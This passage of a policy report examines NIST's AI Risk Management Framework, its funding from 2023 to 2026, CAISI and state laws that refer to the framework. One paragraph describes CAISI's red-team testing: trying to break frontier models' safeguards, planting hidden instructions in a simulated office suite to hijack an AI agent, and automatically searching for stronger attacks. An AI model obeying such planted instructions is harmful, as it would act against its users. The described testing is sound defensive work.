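NIST had more freedom over thresholds, but it chose not to suggest any numbers, even non-binding ones. The design principles at the end of the document include a commitment to a catalog of outcomes instead of "one-size-fits-all requirements". Tabassi gave a fuller reason in *Balancing Knowledge and Governance*, her 2023 testimony to Congress: accuracy figures alone cannot show whether an organization should deploy a system, because the tolerable error rate falls as the possible harm rises. An error rate that is fine for film recommendations would be alarming in medical diagnosis.

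That is a good argument against one number for every use of AI, but a weaker one against suggested limits for a particular use such as hiring, where the four-fifths rule already offered a starting point. The shortage of agreed measurement methods is a better reason not to set limits, since a threshold means little if two competent testers would get different results from the same system. More research on measurement could help, and Congress had just increased NIST's AI funding for this kind of work.

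The AI RMF is also hard to audit. Roughly half of the 72 subcategories call for the organization to document something. An outside auditor can check that a document exists, but the Core gives little basis for judging whether it is good enough. Organizations may also choose their own subcategories, limits and profile format, which makes the framework easier to adopt but means that "we follow the AI RMF" can describe very different amounts of work. NIST responds that it did not write the Core as a checklist, and that organizations differ too much in size and resources for a single standard of completeness.

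When NIST published the AI RMF, it had no evidence that the framework made systems safer or fairer. It listed evaluations of the framework's effectiveness, including ways to measure real improvements in trustworthiness, as future work. It also encouraged users to check whether their risk management had improved.

The remaining problem is that work on the framework began well before generative AI, which produces text and images, started making headlines, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2023) pointed out. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, after the last workshop and eight weeks before NIST published the framework. Version 1.0 includes generative models among the types of system to identify, calls for monitoring of pre-trained models and warns that the failures of large ones are hard to predict, but it mentions these points only briefly and gives no detailed guidance on any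 of them.

General-purpose models are also hard to fit into Map, where an organization starts from a system's intended purpose and setting. While a hiring model has one main use, a general-purpose model may have millions of users doing things its developer never planned for, and NIST observes that developers often lack information about how others will use their systems. NIST's remedy was to keep the Core general, leave specific technologies to profiles and treat the AI RMF as a "living document". It promised regular reviews, but expected the review with formal input from the AI community "no later than 2028".

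## 2023 to 2026: what followed from the money and the framework

NIST's work in the rest of fiscal year 2023, after it published the AI RMF, is fairly easy to list, but it is much harder to say which of that work the $4 million increase paid for.

### The rest of fiscal year 2023

In March 2023 NIST opened the Trustworthy and Responsible AI Resource Center, a website with the framework, the Playbook, a glossary and a collection of measurement methods. In June it started a public working group on generative AI. About 1,000 volunteers took part, according to Tabassi's October 2023 testimony. NIST staff led the group, which worked on testing models before release, tracing the origin of digital content, disclosing incidents, and governance.

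Congress had told NIST to develop resources for training and testing AI systems. The resource center partly met this instruction. Tabassi promised that NIST would add some public data sets "in the coming months", so the center did not yet have them when the fiscal year ended on 30 September.

Congress had also encouraged work on algorithmic bias. Tabassi told the subcommittees that NIST had "significantly expanded" its bias research, but the main publication cited in support was the 2022 report, which predates the omnibus. NIST was still planning new evaluations that would look for harms as well as errors. Some other items on the list had also started before the omnibus. For example, the United States and Britain announced their $1.6 million prize competition for privacy technology in 2021, although they presented the winners in March 2023.

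Neither Tabassi nor the list of AI accomplishments in NIST's *Fiscal Year 2024 Budget Submission to Congress* connects any of this work to the $4 million. The increase may have paid some of the staff who ran the website or the working group, but the roughly $34 million that the AI program already had could also have paid them. The evidence shows only that the work and the increase came in the same year.

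There is better evidence of what the increase did not pay for. In its 2023 request, NIST proposed an AI Collaborative Institute with testbeds for regular benchmarking, but Congress provided about a quarter of the increase NIST wanted, and the institute was apparently delayed. A year later, NIST asked for $5 million more for AI, a third of the earlier amount, to support "new work" through the same institute. It described the institute in almost the same way as before, and the testbeds were still only planned.

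### NSF's institutes and safety grants

NIST also said in its 2024 submission that it would soon launch a joint institute for trustworthy AI with NSF. NSF announced the Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law & Society (TRAILS) in May 2023. The University of Maryland leads the institute, with George Washington University, Morgan State University and Cornell University as partners. NSF and NIST committed $20 million to it. Its researchers study how people affected by AI systems can take part in designing and governing them.

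TRAILS was one of seven AI research institutes that NSF announced together, with total funding of $140 million. That sum covers several years and includes money from other agencies and a company, so it did not all come from the $686 million that Congress allowed NSF for AI in 2023.

The Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program was closer to what AI safety researchers usually mean by safety. It funded research on making machine-learning systems behave safely, including in conditions their designers had not foreseen. NSF ran the $20 million program with two private funders, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, and announced the first $10.9 million in grants in autumn 2023. Even if NSF had paid for all of those grants from its 2023 appropriation, they would have used 1.6% of the AI ceiling. The program fits the appropriators' encouragement of "ethical and safe development", but the appropriators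 had not asked for it.

### NIST's AI money from 2024 to 2027

After 2023, NIST's AI program grew while its laboratories as a whole lost money. The table leaves out earmarks.

| Fiscal year | Request | Enacted for laboratories, without earmarks | Sums named for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $5.0 million more for AI | $857.2 million | Up to $10 million of existing money for the AI Safety Institute |
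| 2025 | $47.7 million more for AI | $857.2 million | $10.0 million of existing money, under NIST's own plan |
| 2026 | $325 million less for NIST as a whole | $843.9 million | At least $55 million for AI; up to $10 million for CAISI |
| 2027 | $17.0 million more for CAISI | Pending in June 2026 (House bill: $725.4 million) | Pending |

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute at NIST in November 2023 to test advanced AI models and research their safety. The institute started without new money. Szakal (2024) told NIST's advisory committee in *NIST Budget Update* that Congress had cut laboratory funding from $890.5 million to $857.2 million, and that NIST would reprogram up to $10 million of the smaller amount from other laboratory work to the institute. Earmarks in the same account, STRS, rose from $62.5 million to $222.8 million, so the account's total grew even though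 laboratory funding fell.

In March 2024, NIST requested $47.7 million more for AI research, testing and standards in fiscal year 2025 (NIST, 2024). This was the largest AI increase it had sought in these years, more than three times the $15 million it had requested for 2023. The money would have paid for the institute, testing infrastructure, technical guidance, and help for organizations that wanted to use frameworks.

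Congress passed a full-year continuing act for that year instead of a regular appropriation. The act kept the laboratories at $857.2 million and contained no earmarks for NIST. *NIST Budget Update* (Szakal, 2025) reported a plan to spend $10.0 million of this on AI. NIST probably moved that amount from other work, as it had the year before. It can hardly have been the whole AI program, since the floor in 2023 was already about $38 million. By May 2025 NIST had also lost about 420 employees, roughly one in seven of the 3,000 it had in 2022, through departure programs and cuts to probationary staff.

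**2026.** In June 2025, the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The administration requested $832.0 million for all of NIST for 2026, a cut of more than a quarter. Congress instead gave NIST $1,847.1 million in the final act. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* reports that President Trump signed the act as Public Law 119-74. The Senate Appropriations Committee presented the funding as a rejection of the administration's plan to cut $150 million from research and standards work.

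That total, like the one for 2023, has to be read carefully. More than a third of it, $663.2 million, was for earmarks, and NIST's laboratories got $13.3 million less than in 2025.

AI did better than the rest. Federal Budget IQ, a newsletter on federal spending, quotes the explanatory statement as giving "no less than" $55 million for AI at NIST and "up to" $10 million for CAISI. This time the appropriators stated a total, so the base doesn't have to be reconstructed from the previous year, as it did with the $4 million. The $55 million is about 45% more than AIP's estimate of $38 million for 2023, three years earlier. AI's share of the laboratories' money rose from 4.3% to 6.5%. The two dollar figures may not cover exactly the same work, but it is clear enough that AI funding increased.

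The legal basis did not change, because the act, as printed in the Congressional Record's *Volume 172, Number 5* (2026), has the same kind of general clause on the explanatory statement as the 2023 omnibus. The AI program got a minimum funding level, but CAISI got only a maximum.

For 2027, the administration wants to cut laboratory funding to $729.2 million and spend much more of that on CAISI. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) lists a $17.0 million increase for the center, from $11.0 million to $28.0 million, but does not explain why the starting figure is $1 million above the 2026 ceiling.

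The House Appropriations Committee approved its bill by 32 votes to 28 on 13 May 2026, according to the American Educational Research Association's *House Appropriations Committee Advances FY 2027 CJS Bill Affecting NSF* (2026). The bill would give NIST $1,299.8 million, compared with the $854.0 million the administration requested. Almost all of the difference is for earmarks and a manufacturing program that the administration wanted to end. The committee proposed $725.4 million for the laboratories, slightly less than the administration did. The committee's Democrats put the drop from 2026 at $119 million. In mid-June the House and Senate still had to agree on a final text, so these figures are proposals, as was the House's $9 million for AI in 2022.

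NSF faces larger cuts. The administration asked Congress to reduce NSF's budget by almost 55%, and the House committee proposed $7.0 billion, about 20% less than in 2026, according to the *FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Analysis* (2026) by COSSA, an association of social science organizations.

### Did NIST have enough money?

Advocates of a bigger budget have made much the same argument since 2023, that NIST's AI duties are growing faster than its resources. The AI company Anthropic urged Congress to invest more in NIST in April 2023. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argued in its *Policy Memo Robust Funding for Federal AI Capacity* (2025) that Congress should provide the full $47.7 million. It warned that the mismatch between fast AI progress and NIST's "limited resources" would hold back innovation and leave the country poorly equipped to handle the risks. In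 May 2025, after Congress had passed the flat budget, a coalition reminded House appropriators of the same request in Public Knowledge's *FY26 NIST Funding Coalition Letter House* (2025).

Members of Congress have also asked for "full resourcing" of NIST's AI initiatives, in a letter to the leading House appropriators published as ARI's *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). They mention that Congress had just appropriated $1.85 billion for NIST. This weakens their argument, because the figure includes the earmarks and makes NIST look much better off than it is.

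The advocates are right about the trend. Between 2023 and 2026, the laboratories' funding fell by 5% before adjusting for inflation. Meanwhile, the White House gave them more tasks. According to NIST (2026), the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 names NIST in more than 25 recommended actions.

The case for spending less has come mainly from the Trump administration, and it had little to do with AI. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that when the administration requested the $325 million cut for 2026, it complained that NIST had funded curricula that "advance a radical climate agenda". Objections to those awards are not a reason to spend less on testing AI, and the administration later asked for more than twice as much for CAISI.

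NIST's buildings are a more serious competing use of the money. Szakal's 2024 presentation lists a maintenance backlog of over $1 billion. For 2025, NIST wanted $178.3 million to modernize a single building, almost four times the AI increase. Scientists in that building maintain the radiation measurements that every mammogram in the country relies on for accuracy. Congress had just cut the money for NIST's own facilities from $130.0 million to $87.8 million. An appropriator could reasonably put steam pipes and radiation standards ahead of AI, especially since the Fiscal Responsibility Act, a 2023 budget deal, limited the total available.

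How much money NIST needs also depends on which job it is supposed to do. Keeping a voluntary framework up to date costs relatively little, since outsiders write comments and sit in working groups for free. Testing the most capable models costs more, because NIST has to pay for specialists in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology, and for people who can build realistic tests and keep changing them as the models improve.

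By March 2026 CAISI was doing much of this second job. It had agreements with three frontier AI companies that gave it access to models before and after release and permission to try to break their safeguards. It led a task force of security and science agencies on AI's dangers to national security. For one set of experiments, its staff built a copy of an office software suite and filled it with thousands of realistic files to test whether hidden instructions could hijack an AI agent working there. They also built a system that searches automatically for stronger attacks, because ordinary security benchmarks often overstate how safe models are against attackers who adapt.

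A budget of about $10 million is small for that range of work. The companies whose models CAISI tests spend far more on building them. CAISI also needs the companies' agreement to access the models, because NIST has no power to demand it. A 2026 House bill published by Rep. Lieu's office opens with a section that would add the center to the 2020 Act.

The stated purpose of the money has also changed. In 2024 NIST wanted its increase for "safe development and responsible use of AI". In the 2027 request, the first aims are faster innovation and American "dominance" over foreign competitors, and the planned work includes analyzing Chinese models. The practical work has changed less, since tests for cyber, chemical and biological dangers remain central to it. But the 2027 increase is for CAISI, and NIST did not list the AI RMF among the uses for it.

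### The framework after version 1.0

The June 2023 working group led to the first large addition to the framework, the Generative AI Profile (NIST AI 600-1), which NIST published in July 2024. The profile lists twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse, including confident false statements, help with making weapons, and leaks of private data. It suggests more than 200 actions to address these risks, arranged under the subcategories of the Core. The working group's four topics appear throughout the document.

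The profile filled the most obvious gap in version 1.0 about twenty months after the release of ChatGPT. Work on it continued after fiscal year 2023 ended, so the 2023 appropriation may have paid for the start of the drafting and the smaller 2024 budget for the rest.

Some states then gave the voluntary documents a limited legal role. Colorado's AI act of 2024 (SB 24-205), as originally passed, covered discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as hiring and lending. A company that found and fixed a violation could defend itself by showing that it followed the latest version of the AI RMF or a comparable framework. Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (HB 149), which took effect in January 2026, offers a similar defense and refers to the most recent version of the Generative AI Profile. AI Era's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF)*, an anonymous online guide,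 also lists Virginia, but this is doubtful because the governor vetoed the state's main AI bill in March 2025.

The link has been weaker for federal agencies. In March 2024, the White House budget office encouraged them in memorandum M-24-10 to draw on the AI RMF for good practice. The Trump administration replaced the memorandum a year later.

Under these state laws, a company's "compliance" with the AI RMF matters in court, but the framework lets each user pick its own subcategories and risk tolerance. A court would therefore have to decide how much of the framework a company must follow before it can claim the defense. Because the laws refer to the latest version, if NIST rewrites the framework, it also changes the standard in those laws without a vote by any state legislature.

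In its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, the White House told NIST to revise the AI RMF to "eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change". The White House presented this as part of protecting free speech and keeping AI free of ideological bias.

It is unclear how much of the framework NIST would have to remove. The clearest target is a category under Govern that asks organizations to prioritize workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility when they manage AI risk. The order does not mention fairness or harmful bias, which make up one of the framework's seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. Congress required common definitions for fairness in the 2020 Act, so NIST would have a weak legal case for dropping that characteristic altogether. Removing references to misinformation would affect the Generative AI Profile more, since one of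 its twelve risks is damage to the integrity of information, but the order names only the framework.

The revision has been slow for what could have been a short edit. In March 2026 NIST still listed a revised framework among things to come. In August, thirteen months after the order, NIST's online copy of *AI RMF 1.0* (2023) carried a notice that a revised version was "in progress". Companies and state laws still had to rely on version 1.0. NIST may be using the revision to make a broader update, which version 1.0 could use after more than three years of rapid change in AI. Staff losses may also have contributed to the delay. NIST did not give a reason in either the March listing or the August notice.

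NIST has meanwhile continued to work on additions to the framework. In April 2026 it released a concept note for a profile on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems. AI Governance Handbook's *US Federal*, an online guide, dates the note to April 7. A concept note is an early outline, like the concept paper that preceded the framework's first draft.

Much of NIST's newer guidance is separate from the AI RMF. CAISI has drafted practices for running automated evaluations so that others can check and repeat them, and NIST has published on monitoring AI systems after deployment. In July 2026 NIST launched the AI Technology Evaluation, a platform that grades models in selected areas on data available only through the program (Kelley 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Keeping the test data unpublished prevents developers from training models on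 the answers. The platform is much closer than the 2023 website to what Congress had in mind when it asked for resources to test and compare AI systems, and it is the kind of measurement work that users of the AI RMF need.

Most recently, in September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of AI. *'Super Intelligence'* (Croxton, 2026) describes this as rebranding AI with an existing term of art. NIST has followed the order in its newer material. *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a November NIST notice asking for comments on a draft, calls the center CAISSI. NIST's main AI page, as updated on 30 September, still listed the AI Risk Management Framework under its old name.
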